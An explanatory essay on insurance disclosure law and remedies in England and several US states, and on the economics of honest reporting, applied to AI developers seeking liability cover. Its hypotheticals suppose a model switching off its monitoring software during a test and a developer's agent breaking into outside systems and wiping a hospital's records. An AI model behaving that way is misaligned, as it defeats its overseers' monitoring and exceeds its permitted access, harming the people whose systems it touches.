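# Insurance disclosure duties and honest reporting by AI developers

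## What must a company tell its insurer?

Insurance disclosure duties are legal rules that require a person or company buying insurance to describe the risk truthfully before the contract begins. English judges were enforcing them by the mid-eighteenth century, and versions of them still govern business insurance in England and across the United States. A buyer who breaks them can lose some or all of the cover, often after making a large claim, because insurers tend not to reread the application closely until then.

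Insurance disclosure rules could matter to a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a company knows a great deal about what its systems can do and how they have misbehaved, and outsiders mostly have to take its word for it. If it had insurance it was afraid to lose, it would have a financial reason to tell the truth to at least one outsider, its insurer. The strength of that reason depends on several things, starting with what the law requires a buyer to disclose.

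The buyer of an insurance policy pays the insurer a premium, and in return the insurer promises to pay if a particular kind of loss occurs. In underwriting, the insurer judges a risk, decides whether to accept it, and sets the price and terms. Liability insurance, the kind most relevant to AI developers, pays what the policyholder owes to others it has harmed, and usually the cost of defending the lawsuit. If a developer's software agent destroyed a hospital's records and the hospital sued, the developer would claim on its liability policy.

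The buyer of insurance knows the risk and the insurer does not. Suppose two developers look identical from outside, but one can expect to cause $1 million of insured losses in a year and the other $9 million. An insurer who can't tell them apart has to charge each about $5 million to break even. At that price the careful developer goes without insurance and the reckless one buys it, leaving the insurer with a $9 million risk for a $5 million premium. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that the worst risks are the most eager to buy at any given price. Moral hazard is a different problem that starts after the sale. A policyholder who no longer bears the full cost of an accident has less reason to prevent one, so an insured developer might skip a round of testing that it would have paid for when its own money was at stake.

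A duty to disclose directly addresses adverse selection. *The common law pre contractual duty of disclosure* explains that the burden falls on the buyer because an insurer who lacks the facts cannot properly decide whether to take a risk or what premium to charge. The duty helps less with moral hazard, though an insurer who knows the facts can at least write conditions into the policy. In most other contracts, the law leaves each side to look after itself, but insurance contracts are subject to what lawyers call utmost good faith, the principle that both sides must deal openly with each other.

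### Carter v Boehm

The usual starting point for that principle is *Carter v Boehm*, which Lord Mansfield, Chief Justice of the King's Bench in London, decided in 1766. The policyholder won, although people often cite the case for the proposition that a policyholder who conceals something loses his cover. The reasons he won are as much a part of the rule as the duty to disclose.

Fort Marlborough, on the west coast of Sumatra, was a post where the East India Company bought pepper. Its governor, Carter, also traded on his own account, as Company men commonly did, and kept private goods there that he valued at £20,000. In *Carter v Boehm*, the historian Pearson reconstructs what Carter knew about the danger to the fort. In August 1759, while Britain and France were at war, Carter received a letter from a Company agent at the Cape, who had learned from French officers that the French had planned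 to attack the fort late in 1758 but had dropped the idea. Carter and his council ordered a plan of defence and a survey of their military supplies. In September he and a colleague wrote to the Company's secret committee that the fort could not hold out against the French and that trying to defend it would mean losing everything. By the same ship, he sent a private letter asking his brother in London to buy insurance against an attack by a European enemy.

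The ship reached the Thames in mid-April 1760. On 9 May Charles Boehm, a merchant and a director of the Bank of England, signed the policy. He agreed to pay £10,000 if a foreign enemy took the fort between 16 October 1759 and 16 October 1760, and he charged £400, more than the governor earned in a year. The fort had already fallen. Two French warships had appeared off it on 1 April, and the French had landed two days later. Sumatra was at least six months from London by sail, so neither Boehm nor the brother could have heard.

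Boehm refused to pay. According to the contemporary law report of *Carter v Boehm*, his lawyers argued that an insurer has a right to know everything the insured knows, and that the governor had hidden both the weakness of the fort and the likelihood of a French attack. Their strong evidence was an admission by the broker who arranged the policy, who said under cross-examination that he did not believe Boehm would have taken on the policy had he seen the governor's two letters. Carter's side replied that every merchant on the London exchange knew the state of the fort, and that a policyholder must reveal facts but need not reveal his own speculations about them. A special jury of merchants found for Carter. Boehm asked for a new trial, and the Court of King's Bench refused.

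Summaries can easily obscure this. The law report's headnote consists only of "Concealment will avoid a policy of assurance", which is a fair statement of the rule but leaves out who won. The report and later accounts also disagree about which Carter was which. In the report, George is the governor and Roger is the brother who bought the policy, while Pearson has Roger in Sumatra and George in London. This difference doesn't affect the law, and the accounts agree on the result.

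Tilley (2016), in *French attack heralds hallmark of British law*, discusses Mansfield's judgment at length. In the famous first half, Mansfield reasoned that usually only the insured knows the facts needed to work out the odds, and the underwriter trusts him not to hold any back. If the insured does hold one back, even by mistake and without intending fraud, the policy is void, because the insurer has taken on a different risk from the one he thought he was taking.

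Mansfield then set limits on the duty. Either side may stay innocently silent about matters that both can judge for themselves. The insured need not mention what the underwriter already knows, ought to know, or has waived being told. Nearly all of these limits counted against Boehm. Anyone familiar with Indian affairs knew what sort of place Fort Marlborough was, and anyone else could have found out by asking. A London underwriter in May 1760, with news of the war and of both navies, could judge the chance of an attack better than a governor writing from Sumatra the previous September. Mansfield called the governor's fear of a French attack "mere speculation", and he did not think that the abandoned plan of 1758 changed the risk. He dismissed the broker's testimony as opinion formed after the event.

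Lord Mansfield seems to have been most annoyed that Boehm had not asked. Boehm knew that he was insuring the governor, that the governor must know the state of the place, and that a man in that position could not properly advertise its weaknesses. "With this knowledge, without asking a question, he underwrote." If Boehm could now avoid paying, a rule against fraud would help insurers commit it. An insurer could take the premium, keep quiet about what he had not been told, and bring it up only if the loss occurred.

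On the facts, Pearson allows that Mansfield may have given too little weight to the intelligence that reached the fort in 1759, which had worried the governor enough that he started strengthening his defences while he was buying insurance. A developer that rushed to restrict a model in the same month that it applied for cover would face similarly awkward questions about what it knew. Still, the judgment left English law with a duty on the buyer to volunteer what only the buyer can know, while preventing the insurer from complaining about what it could have learned by taking an ordinary interest.

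### From the 1906 Act to the duty of fair presentation

Parliament put the case law into a statute, the *Marine Insurance Act 1906*. Its disclosure rules also stated the law for non-marine insurance, as i-law's *The exceptions to the duty of disclosure at placing* confirms. Section 17 based the contract on utmost good faith and let either party avoid it (cancel it as if it had never existed) if the other fell short. Section 18 required the buyer to disclose every material circumstance that it knew, or should have known in the ordinary course of business. Section 19 extended the duty to the broker. Section 20 required every material statement that the buyer or its broker made to the insurer during negotiations to be true, except that statements of expectation or belief only had to be made in good faith.

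Section 18 kept Mansfield's limits as exceptions. Unless the insurer asked, the buyer could leave out anything that reduced the risk, anything the insurer knew or should have known, and anything the insurer had waived. The buyer had to disclose everything else that was material, even if the insurer didn't ask.

Lawyers keep three ways of going wrong apart here, and an AI developer could manage any of them.

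- Misrepresentation is a false statement of fact made to the insurer. The application form asks whether any of the developer's agents has ever gained unauthorised access to an outside computer system. One has, and the developer answers no.
- Non-disclosure is a failure to mention a material fact that the applicant had a duty to volunteer. The form has no question about internal testing. In a test the previous month a model switched off the software that was monitoring it, and the developer leaves this out.
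- A warranty is a promise in the policy itself that something is true or will be done. The developer promises to run a fixed set of tests for dangerous capabilities before every release, and then releases a model without running them. It may have been perfectly candid on the day it bought the policy. It has broken a term of the contract, and that can end or suspend the cover.

Misrepresentation and non-disclosure can overlap. A developer that reports three incidents when there were seven has both misstated the total and failed to disclose the other four. Lord Mustill, one of the judges in the next case, said that the line between the two is often imperceptible in practice.

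Both wrongs depend on the word "material". Under the 1906 Act, a circumstance was material if it "would influence the judgment of a prudent insurer" about the price or about whether to accept the business. This left unclear whether a fact was material if a prudent insurer would have weighed it and then done exactly the same thing. The answer mattered a great deal because the Act's only remedy was to let the insurer cancel the entire policy, even if it would merely have charged a little more.

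The question reached the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, in *Pan Atlantic v Pine Top* in 1994. Fancourt and Gouge (1994) set out the facts in *The English law of non-disclosure revised*. Pan Atlantic insured American liability risks, and from 1980 it bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, from Pine Top. When the contract came up for renewal for 1982, Pan Atlantic's broker put the previous year's losses at $235,768, but they were $468,168. The broker also said he had figures for 1977 to 1979 with him, but he did not put them forward, and Pine Top's underwriter did not ask to see them.

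Three of the five judges held that a fact is material if a prudent insurer would have taken it into account, even if it would not have changed the decision. Lord Mustill pointed out that Parliament had written "influence" and could have written "decisively influence". He also argued that a buyer who knows six facts that bear on the risk should plainly disclose all six. If only decisive facts counted, the buyer might honestly conclude that no single one would change the insurer's decision, and could then disclose nothing. Lord Lloyd, dissenting with Lord Templeman, thought that asking what a prudent insurer would have *done* was simpler than asking what it would have liked to know, and fairer to someone who had left a fact out by accident. He cited a nineteenth-century judge who had doubted that business could be carried on if buyers had to disclose everything that might influence an underwriter's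 mind.

The majority's version is clearly more useful to an insurer of AI systems. Hardly anyone today could say which single test result would have changed the price of a policy, and under the dissenters' rule a developer could in good conscience have used that uncertainty as a reason to withhold results.

The Lords made materiality easy to prove but added a second requirement, called inducement. According to the summary of *Pan Atlantic Insurance Co Ltd and Another v Pine Top Insurance Co*, the insurer must show both that the fact was material and that the misstatement or silence actually led it to make the contract on the terms it did. Inducement is tested against the underwriter who actually signed, rather than the imaginary prudent underwriter used to test materiality. Fancourt and Gouge give the example of the over-enthusiastic underwriters of the 1970s and 1980s, who might have taken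 a risk on the same terms whatever anyone told them. It would be unjust to let them rely on what would have mattered to a more careful, hypothetical underwriter. The requirement applies even where the buyer lied, although a court may then presume inducement, making it easier to prove. An insurer so eager for a share of the AI market that it would have signed on the same terms anyway would have trouble proving inducement.

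For contracts made on or after 12 August 2016, the *Insurance Act 2015* replaces sections 18 to 20 of the old Act with a duty of fair presentation. The duty applies to business policyholders, including any AI developer buying liability cover. Consumers need only take reasonable care to answer the insurer's questions fully and accurately, as CILA's *The Duty of Fair Presentation* (2024) explains.

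Under section 3, a business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know (the Act has detailed rules on whose knowledge inside a company counts). Failing that, it can comply by giving the insurer enough information to put a prudent insurer on notice that it needs to ask more. The Act thus adopts Mansfield's point against Boehm that an insurer who has seen the warning signs must follow them up. The presentation must also be reasonably clear and accessible, so handing over thousands of pages of undigested logs would not comply. Factual statements must be substantially correct, and statements of expectation or belief must be made in good faith. A business still need not disclose what the insurer knows, ought to know or waives, unless the insurer asks.

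Section 7 keeps the prudent insurer test and the word "influence", so the majority's reading in *Pan Atlantic* still fits the text. Section 8 now puts the inducement requirement in the statute too. The insurer has a remedy only if it can show that, without the breach, it would have refused the contract or agreed to it only on different terms. The remedy depends largely on whether the breach was deliberate or reckless, or neither.

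Section 7 of the 2015 Act also lists examples of things that may be material, including "any particular concerns which led the insured to seek insurance cover for the risk". Governor Carter's letter to his brother expressed concerns of this kind. Mansfield thought the governor's fears were his own business, but under the Act a court could well decide that the insurer should have been told about them. Carter might still win on the ground that everyone in the trade knew the fort was weak. A developer that seeks more cover because its own researchers have become alarmed about a model is in a similar position, except that less about its risk is common knowledge.

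### The American rules

American law started from the same English cases but has mostly moved away from them, except in marine insurance. In most states, an applicant must answer the insurer's questions truthfully and must not fraudulently conceal a material fact. An applicant that innocently fails to mention something the insurer never asked about does not ordinarily lose its cover. The insurer and whoever drafts its application form therefore have to do much more to find out the relevant facts.

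Section 3105 of New York's insurance law, for example, concerns only representations, which it defines as statements "as to past or present fact" made to the insurer to bring about the contract (reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Representations by the insured*, 2014). It contains nothing about facts the applicant left out. A false statement defeats the policy only if it was material, and it is material only if the insurer, knowing the truth, would have refused "to make such contract". This is closer to Lord Lloyd's test than to Lord Mustill's, because a fact that the insurer would merely have considered is not material. The phrase "such contract" is open to interpretation, so an insurer that would have sold the cover at twice the premium can argue that it would have refused the contract at the lower price. Courts may look at how the insurer treated similar applicants to decide what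 it would have done.

If the insurer does meet the test, the policyholder can lose all coverage under the policy. New York Appellate Digest's *Material Misrepresentation Rendered Insurance Policy Void Ab Initio* reports a case in which an applicant had stated that no roofing work would be done. The statement was false, and the court allowed the insurer to treat the policy as void from the beginning.

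California kept much more of the older duty. California Legislative Information's *California Insurance Code* defines concealment as neglecting to communicate what one knows and ought to communicate (section 330). Concealment entitles the injured party to rescind, "whether intentional or unintentional" (section 331). Each side must communicate, in good faith, all the facts it knows that are material, or that it believes to be material, and that the other side has no means of finding out (section 332). Materiality depends on the probable and reasonable influence of the facts on the party entitled to hear them, in weighing up the contract or "in making his inquiries" (section 334). A fact can therefore be material in California merely because it would have prompted the insurer to ask another question, whereas in New York it would have to have led to a refusal.

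In the earlier example, the developer's model switched off its monitoring software in a test, but the form had no question about tests. An English court would find the developer in breach, however innocent the omission, if a prudent insurer would have wanted to weigh the incident and this insurer would have acted differently had it known. A Californian insurer could also seek to rescind the policy, since it had no means of learning about an internal test. In New York the policy would probably stand unless the insurer could prove fraud. But the developer could lose its cover in all three places for its false answer about unauthorised access. The differences between the three laws matter in practice because several leading developers are based in California, while a policy may name the law of New York or England.

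California law has exceptions similar to Mansfield's. Unless the insurer asks, a buyer need not mention what the insurer knows or, using ordinary care, ought to know. The insurer can also lose its right to be told a fact if it fails to follow up on an obvious hint. These exceptions apply only to silence, so they don't help someone who gives a false answer. In a California Supreme Court decision archived on SCOCAL, a woman applying for insurance had given untrue answers about her surgical history, although the insurer's medical examiner could see the scar. The court held that the insurer's knowledge of the scar did not excuse the answers. Likewise, an AI developer could not defend a false statement on its insurance form by pointing out that newspapers had reported the truth.

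Under section 339 of the California Insurance Code, neither side has to disclose its own judgment on the matters in question, even when asked. Carter's lawyers argued for something similar in 1766, when they separated facts from speculations. A Californian developer would have to disclose that its model helped to design a pathogen in a test, if the result was material and the insurer could not learn of it elsewhere, but it could decline to say how likely its safety team thinks a catastrophe is. Forecasts also fall outside New York's section 3105, because New York defines a representation as a statement of past or present fact. In England, a developer that gives the insurer a forecast must at least believe it, and it may also have to disclose the worry that led it to seek insurance.

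## What happens when an insurer finds it was misled?

Insurers usually discover a breach of the disclosure rules only after a loss. Suppose a developer's software agent destroys a hospital group's records, and the hospitals win $100 million in damages. The developer had paid $6 million for a year of liability cover, with a limit high enough to meet the whole claim. Its insurance application stated that none of its agents had ever gained unauthorised access to an outside computer system, but the insurer now learns that one had.

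The traditional remedy is rescission, which cancels the policy from its first day. An ordinary cancellation ends cover only from the date of cancellation, so an accident the month before is still insured.

### How an insurer rescinds

The insurer normally starts by writing to the developer to say that it is investigating and reserves its rights in the meantime. It has to be careful at this stage, because an insurer that knows the truth and then treats the policy as still in force, for instance by collecting the next premium instalment, can lose the right to rescind. English lawyers call this affirming the contract, and American lawyers usually call it waiver.

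The insurer must then prove the falsehood or omission, and normally materiality and inducement as well. Some American states add further requirements.

The insurer then has to decide whether to rescind the policy, and notify the policyholder, reasonably quickly. In Texas, an insurer that wants to rely on a false application has 90 days after discovering the falsehood to give notice that it refuses to be bound by the policy. Insurers don't usually need a court's permission to rescind. A developer that disagrees can sue on the policy, and the court then decides whether the insurer was entitled to rescind.

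If the policy is treated as if it never existed, the insurer had no right to the premium and must normally return the $6 million. In California, a party that rescinds must return, or offer to return, everything of value it received under the contract. England's 1906 Act also required the insurer to refund the premium, unless the policyholder was guilty of fraud or illegality.

The insurer can also ask for the return of claims it has already paid, because those payments have lost their legal basis. If it had paid the developer $3 million in February over something unrelated, the simplest way to recover that money would be to deduct it from the refund. The developer would end up with $3 million in cash, the hospitals' $100 million bill, and no cover for anything else that went wrong that year, including accidents unrelated to the false answer.

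### Why the old English rule was all or nothing

Under the 1906 Act, an insurer could only avoid the whole policy or pay the whole claim, however serious or minor the breach. Insurance Times calls this old approach "all-or-nothing". If the developer had innocently left out a fact that would have added $50,000 to its premium, it would have lost its $100 million claim, just as it would have for deliberately lying about something that made it uninsurable.

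A judge who thought this too harsh could avoid it only by finding that there had been no breach, or that the breach had not influenced the insurer, and then the insurer had to pay the claim in full. The rule survives in some places, including Singapore, which still applies a version of the 1906 Act without the British reforms (Davey, 2025, *Fair presentation of the risk in the twenty-first century*).

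### Schedule 1 of the 2015 Act

Schedule 1 of the *Insurance Act 2015* replaced the single remedy with several. Which one applies depends on whether the breach was deliberate or reckless and, if it was neither, on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth.

A breach is deliberate if the policyholder knew it was failing to make a fair presentation, and reckless if it did not care. The *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015) add that recklessness is meant to be worse than carelessness. A risk manager who forgot to ask the safety team about incidents was probably careless. One who suspected the team had something awkward to report, and sent the form anyway without caring whether it was right, looks reckless. The insurer has to prove that the breach was deliberate or reckless.

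After a deliberate or reckless breach, the insurer may avoid the policy, refuse every claim and keep the premium. For any other breach, including an entirely innocent one, the insurer gets roughly the contract that it would have made. If it would have refused the risk on any terms, it may avoid the policy but must return the premium. If it would have added terms, the policy is read as though they had been there from the start. If it would have charged more, it may reduce the claim in proportion:

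Percentage of the claim payable = premium actually charged ÷ premium that the insurer would have charged × 100

Suppose the developer should have paid $10 million for its cover. It paid $6 million, or 60% of the right price, so the insurer pays 60% of the claim. The table shows the outcome of the hospitals' $100 million claim in every branch. The exclusion and the $20 million excess (the part of a loss that the policyholder bears) are only examples of extra terms.

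| What the insurer proves | What it pays | What happens to the $6 million premium |
|---|---|---|
| The breach was deliberate or reckless, and the truth would have changed its decision or its terms | Nothing | The insurer keeps it |
| The breach was not deliberate or reckless, but it would have refused the risk | Nothing | The insurer returns it |
| It would have excluded this kind of loss | Nothing | The insurer keeps it |
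| It would have imposed a $20 million excess | $80 million | The insurer keeps it |
| It would have charged $10 million | $60 million | The insurer keeps it |
| It would have charged $10 million and imposed the excess | $48 million | The insurer keeps it |
| It cannot prove that it would have done anything differently | $100 million | The insurer keeps it |

Under the official notes to Schedule 1 of the *Insurance Act 2015*, an insurer can apply both the missing terms and the proportionate reduction. The insurer first subtracts the excess from the claim, leaving $80 million, and then pays 60% of that, which is $48 million.

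The inducement requirement in section 8 covers every breach, so even an insurer alleging a deliberate or reckless one must show that it would have acted differently had it known the truth. Insurance Times goes too far when it suggests that such an insurer need not show what it would have done. The insurer is only excused from showing *how* differently it would have acted. If the truth would have raised the developer's premium from $6 million to $6.1 million, a deliberate lie costs the developer the entire $100 million, whereas a careless mistake about the same fact would reduce the payment by only about $1.6 million. Whether such penalties deter anyone depends partly on how likely the insurer is to discover the breach.

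The reduction depends on the gap in premium, not directly on the size of the misstatement. The Financial Ombudsman Service, a British body that settles complaints against financial firms, considered the case of a homeowner who had told his insurer that his house would cost £151,110 to rebuild when the better figure was £363,000. The insurer offered 41.62% of the claim, the ratio of the two rebuilding costs. The ombudsman explained that the correct ratio is the premium paid to the premium the insurer would have charged. A developer that reported three incidents out of seven would therefore not automatically receive three-sevenths of its claim. If reporting the other four would have raised the premium by a tenth, it would receive about 91%.

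Schedule 1 has separate rules for changes made during a policy's term. Suppose a developer bought its policy honestly in January, but in July lied about a new product's test results when asking the insurer to cover it. The insurer may treat the policy as having ended in July and keep all the premium, but the policy still covers an accident in March. If the developer instead made an innocent mistake in July, and the insurer would have refused the change had it known the truth, the insurer can generally treat the change as never having happened. The original policy continues, and the insurer returns any extra premium.

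### Proving what the insurer would have done

If the breach was neither deliberate nor reckless, the remedy depends on what the underwriter would have done had it not been misled. In the hospital example, the insurer saves $60 million if it can persuade a court that it would have turned the developer away rather than charged it $10 million. Underwriters who have just seen a $100 million loss may sincerely believe that they would never have accepted the business.

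The newest English decision found on this point is *Cometsambre v Lloyd's Insurance Company*, from July 2026. According to CMS's *Commercial Court upholds avoidance of insurance policy* (2026), Cometsambre, a Belgian scrap metal dealer, had insured its liability for the ships it chartered. Between May 2020 and October 2021 it had five fires in its scrap, three on ships and two on the quayside. None had led to a claim on the policy, and Cometsambre did not mention them when it renewed in 2022. That June, another fire on a ship led to a large claim.

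The underwriter testified that he would not have renewed at any premium had he known about the five fires, and the court believed him. *Insurance Act 2015*, a briefing by HFW, the insurer's own lawyers, puts the premium at about $10,000 a year, which was tiny compared with what a ship fire could cost. Five fires after twelve clean years also suggested that the risk had changed.

The dealer countered, reasonably, that the same underwriter had renewed another customer's policy after two fires. But that customer had disclosed its fires, a surveyor had found nothing wrong with its cargo, and it paid six times as much. The court also refused to treat the dealer's fires as if they had been reported one at a time, when each might have been forgiven. It considered how the underwriter would have reacted in 2022 to hearing about all five.

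HFW describes the case as a rare win for insurers on fair presentation. An insurer of AI developers might find it hard to repeat, because it would need reliable evidence of how it treated similar risks before the loss, such as underwriting guidelines, pricing models, or a file showing that it had turned away a developer with a similar record. Insurers have few such records in a new line of business. If the insurer had knowingly covered a rival developer whose models had also broken into outside systems, it would have to explain the difference, as Cometsambre's insurer did.

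An insurer can fail to prove what it would have charged even when the policyholder plainly got something wrong. The Financial Ombudsman Service has described a complaint involving a business that had declared too low a sum insured. The service's investigator found that the insurer had not shown what it would have charged otherwise. An insurer that wants to pay only 60% of a claim therefore needs evidence that it would have charged the $10 million premium.

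*Delos v Allianz*, a Court of Appeal decision of July 2025 published by The National Archives, concerns insurers who would have required extra terms. A shipowning company had not told its insurers that its nominee director faced criminal charges. The trial judge thought that if the insurers had known, they would have charged the same premium but insisted on a new director. She also thought the company would have agreed, so she would have given the insurers no remedy.

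The Court of Appeal decided for the company on the different ground that the people whose knowledge counted did not know about the charges and had no duty to ask about them.

On remedy, though, the court was persuaded by the insurers' argument that the Act changes the terms of the policy but includes no assumption that the policyholder would have behaved differently. These remarks do not bind later courts, because the court did not need them to decide the case.

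Suppose a developer's insurer shows that it would have required a human to approve every command an agent sent to an outside system if it had known about the earlier break-in. The developer replies that it would gladly have complied, but on the Court of Appeal's approach this reply is irrelevant. The policy is treated as if it had contained the requirement. Because nobody approved the commands that wiped the hospitals' records, the developer could recover nothing, even though its premium would have been the same.

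### The range of American rules

American states mostly kept rescission and argued about when an insurer may use it. Proportionate reduction is unusual there, though life insurers do something similar for one fact, the customer's age. If a customer gave the wrong age, the policy typically pays what the premium would have bought at the correct age.

The differences are clearest when the mistake is honest. For example, the employee who filled in the developer's form might have believed that no agent had ever broken into anything, because the security team had not told them about a break-in.

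California and New York both let an insurer rescind a policy over an innocent misstatement if it was material. In California the developer would probably lose the whole $100 million. In New York the result would depend on whether the court treated a policy at $10 million as a different contract from one at $6 million. If it did, the developer would again get only its premium back.

In Massachusetts, an insurer can void a policy over a misstatement if the applicant intended to deceive *or* if the matter misstated increased the risk of loss. An applicant that makes an honest mistake can therefore still lose its cover. A history of break-ins would very likely count as increasing the risk.

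Washington State law protects honest applicants much more. For most kinds of insurance other than life and disability, an insurer can't void a policy over a false statement made in the negotiations unless the applicant intended to deceive. Louisiana's statute has similar wording. If the developer's mistake was honest, the insurer would have to pay the full $100 million, even though it had collected $4 million too little. But Washington courts presume intent to deceive when the applicant knew the answer was false, so the developer would need a believable explanation if the person signing the form had seen the incident report.

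Under another group of statutes, it matters whether the misstated fact contributed to the loss. In Missouri and Kansas, a misstatement in an application for life insurance is not material unless the matter misstated actually contributed to the death. If a man hides his heart disease and then dies in a car crash, his family still gets paid. These two statutes apply only to life insurance, so they would not help a developer with a liability policy. Wisconsin's statute applies more widely, but contribution to the loss is only one possible ground for rescission. Rescission requires that the applicant knew or should have known that the statement was false. Beyond that, it is enough that the insurer relied on the statement and that the statement was material.

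So after the same honest mistake, which lowered its premium by $4 million, the developer could recover nothing in California, $60 million in England and $100 million in Washington.

### Warranties

Everything so far concerns what the developer told the insurer before the contract. When a policyholder breaks a warranty, the insurer does not have to prove that it would have acted differently without the promise.

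The 1906 Act required exact compliance with a warranty, whether or not it mattered to the risk. The Court of Appeal's *Lonham Group Limited v Scotbeef Limited & Anor* (2025) illustrates the rule with a case from 1786. A shipowner promised that his ship would leave Liverpool with 50 hands. It left with 46, picked up six more in Anglesey, and was later lost with more than enough men on board. The insurer owed nothing, because its liability had ended when the ship left Liverpool with fewer than 50.

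Insurers then applied this rule to the whole application form by adding a declaration that the applicant's answers formed the "basis of the contract", which turned every answer into a warranty. A single wrong answer released the insurer, even if it was trivial and had not influenced the insurer's decision. If English law still allowed this, a developer that misstated the number of its data centres could lose its cover for a chatbot's bad medical advice.

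Section 9 of the *Insurance Act 2015* abolished these clauses for business insurance, and the parties cannot agree to bring them back. Insurers may still write specific warranties.

Under section 10 of the *Insurance Act 2015*, a policyholder's breach of a warranty suspends cover until the policyholder puts it right. Previously, a breach ended the insurer's liability for good. The insurer is still not liable for any loss that occurs during the suspension, or for any later loss "attributable to something happening" during it.

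Section 11 of the *Insurance Act 2015* applies to terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. An insurer cannot use a breach of such a term to refuse payment if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that actually occurred, in the circumstances in which it occurred. The Act's official notes give the example of a flooded building that had the wrong lock on a window, where the insurer should pay for the flood. The insurer can still rely on a breach that might have made the loss more likely, without proving that it caused the loss.

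### A promise to test every model

Suppose the developer's policy contains the sentence "The developer tests every model before release." The outcome depends largely on whether this describes what the developer was doing when it bought the policy or promises what it will do afterwards.

In the Scotbeef case, a cold-storage company called D&S Storage paid £1,975 for a year of liability cover. It told the insurer that it did business on standard trade terms, which limited its liability to £250 per tonne, and the policy required it to keep doing so. But D&S had never made those terms part of its contract with Scotbeef, a meat company. More than 102 tonnes of Scotbeef's meat went mouldy, and Scotbeef claimed £395,588. The trade terms would have limited D&S's liability for that meat to roughly £26,000.

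The trial judge treated the relevant clauses together as statements about the risk, to which Schedule 1 applied. The judge held the insurer liable because the storage company had honestly believed that the terms were in its contract, and the insurer had not proved that it would have refused the business altogether. The Court of Appeal held that only one clause, which required a full declaration of current trading conditions at the start of the policy, was a representation. The others were warranties about how the company would trade during the policy. The company had broken them before the loss and never remedied the breach, so the insurer owed nothing and did not have to show what it would have charged.

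An insurer that wants the stronger remedy should therefore write that, during the policy period, the developer *will* test every model before releasing it. If the sentence only describes present practice, the insurer is limited to the remedies in Schedule 1 and may have to pay $60 million.

Under the version that promises future testing, if the developer releases a model on 1 March without running the tests, cover is suspended that day. On its face, the suspension applies to the whole policy, including claims about older models that the developer tested properly, although the developer should still be able to recover on many of those claims under section 11. If an agent built on the new model destroys the hospitals' records on 5 March, the insurer will probably owe nothing.

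If the developer runs the tests on 10 March and they find no problems, it can argue that the breach is over. Although the tests were late, under section 10 late compliance is enough if the risk becomes essentially the same as the one the parties originally had in mind. An accident on 20 March would then be insured, unless it resulted from something that happened during the breach, such as the agent installing a faulty script on 5 March. If the tests instead show that the model is good at breaking into hospital networks, and the developer keeps selling it, the argument that the risk is back to normal looks weak.

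The developer might also try to rely on section 11, but it would have to show that skipping the tests *could not* have increased the risk of the hospital records being lost. It could plausibly show this if the tests checked only for help with biological weapons. If they covered how agents behave on outside systems, arguing that the model would probably have passed would not be enough.

The insurer can try to word the policy so that section 11 does not apply. The section excludes terms that define the risk as a whole, so the policy might cover the developer only as a business that releases tested models. A court would then have to decide whether that term does define the risk as a whole, and Gurses (2018) puts this kind of classification at the centre of the debate about section 11. The insurer can also contract out of sections 10 and 11 if the harsher term is clear and the insurer takes sufficient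 steps to bring it to the developer's attention before they enter the contract.

New York reaches a similar result through a different rule. Under section 3106 of its insurance law, a breach of warranty defeats the policy only if it materially increases the risk of a covered loss. If the policy covers distinct kinds of loss, the breach affects only the kinds that the warranty relates to and whose risk the breach materially increased. Skipping the tests on a powerful new agent would probably meet that standard for a claim like the hospitals', but skipping them on a minor update that only changed the model's tone might not. Marine insurance has its own rules. Nebraska law protects policyholders further by requiring that the breach exist at the time of the loss and contribute to it.

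California remains closer to the old English law. An insurer can rescind a policy for breach of a material warranty, and the policy may provide that breach of a specified provision voids it, even if that provision would otherwise be immaterial. A developer in San Francisco should therefore promise to test every model only if it will also test the small ones that nobody in the company thinks of as a release.

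## When does the threat of losing cover make honesty pay?

A developer that lies to its insurer immediately gets a lower premium, but it is penalized only if it later has an accident and the insurer discovers the lie. Economists studying whether such a penalty can keep buyers honest usually start from a market in which lying has no penalty.

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) described that market in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*. All buyers dislike risk and face the same possible loss, but high-risk buyers are more likely to suffer it than low-risk buyers. Each buyer knows which kind it is, but the insurers competing for customers can't tell.

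If every insurer sold full cover at one average price, a rival could offer slightly less cover at a lower price per dollar of cover. Low-risk buyers would switch, because they seldom need the missing part, and most high-risk buyers would stay. The original insurers would then lose money, because they would be charging an average price to high-risk customers. So the only arrangement that can last has two policies. High-risk buyers get full cover at a high price, and low-risk buyers get a cheap policy with so little cover that high-risk buyers don't want it. Low-risk buyers would pay a fair price for full cover, but no insurer can afford to offer it to them, because high-risk buyers would pose as low-risk and buy it too.

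Suppose two developers each have $500 million of assets and could each suffer a $300 million loss. The reckless one has a 4% chance of the loss in a given year and the careful one has a 1% chance. An actuarially fair premium for full cover, which equals the insurer's average payout, would be $12 million for the reckless developer and $3 million for the careful one. Suppose also that losing half its assets would hurt either company equally badly whatever it started with, which is a common way to model caution about risk. An insurer can then offer the careful developer only about $85 million of cover, rather than the full $300 million, at a premium of 1% of the cover. If it offered more at that rate, the reckless developer would prefer that policy to full cover for $12 million.

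In *Adverse Selection and Insurance with Uberrima Fides*, Dixit (1999) added a duty of good faith to this market. As Dionne, Fombaron and Doherty (2012) explain in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Contracting*, the insurer asks about the risk when it sells the policy, checks the answers only if the buyer makes a claim, and can refuse to pay if they were false. This saves a lot of checking, since most policyholders never claim. Dixit assumed that buyers know their own risk and that the insurer can commit in advance to checking a certain share of claims.

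High-risk buyers can then no longer safely pose as low-risk, so insurers can sell low-risk buyers more cover at the low price. High-risk buyers still get full cover at their own fair price, and insurers still break even. Economists call this a Pareto improvement because some buyers gain and nobody loses. In the example, the careful developer could insure the whole $300 million for $3 million plus its share of the checking costs, as long as a reckless developer that also said it was careful would have about a 49% chance of losing its claim.

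### A break-even test

A simpler calculation, offered here only as an illustration, shows what the threat depends on. It assumes that the developer cares only about its average costs and that premiums are actuarially fair. Let

- H be the true chance of a loss,
- D be the chance that the developer claims,
- L be the size of the loss, which the policy covers in full, and
- q be the chance that, after a claim, the insurer catches the lie and pays nothing.

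An honest developer pays a premium of HL and a liar pays DL, so lying saves (H − D)L. The liar loses its cover if it has an accident and the insurer catches it, which costs it qHL on average. Honesty pays only if

qHL > (H − D)L, or q > 1 − D/H.

If the reckless developer claims a 1% risk, it saves $9 million in premium. If the insurer caught every lie, the developer would lose cover worth $12 million on average (4% of $300 million). Honesty therefore pays only if the chance of catching the lie exceeds 9/12, or 75%.

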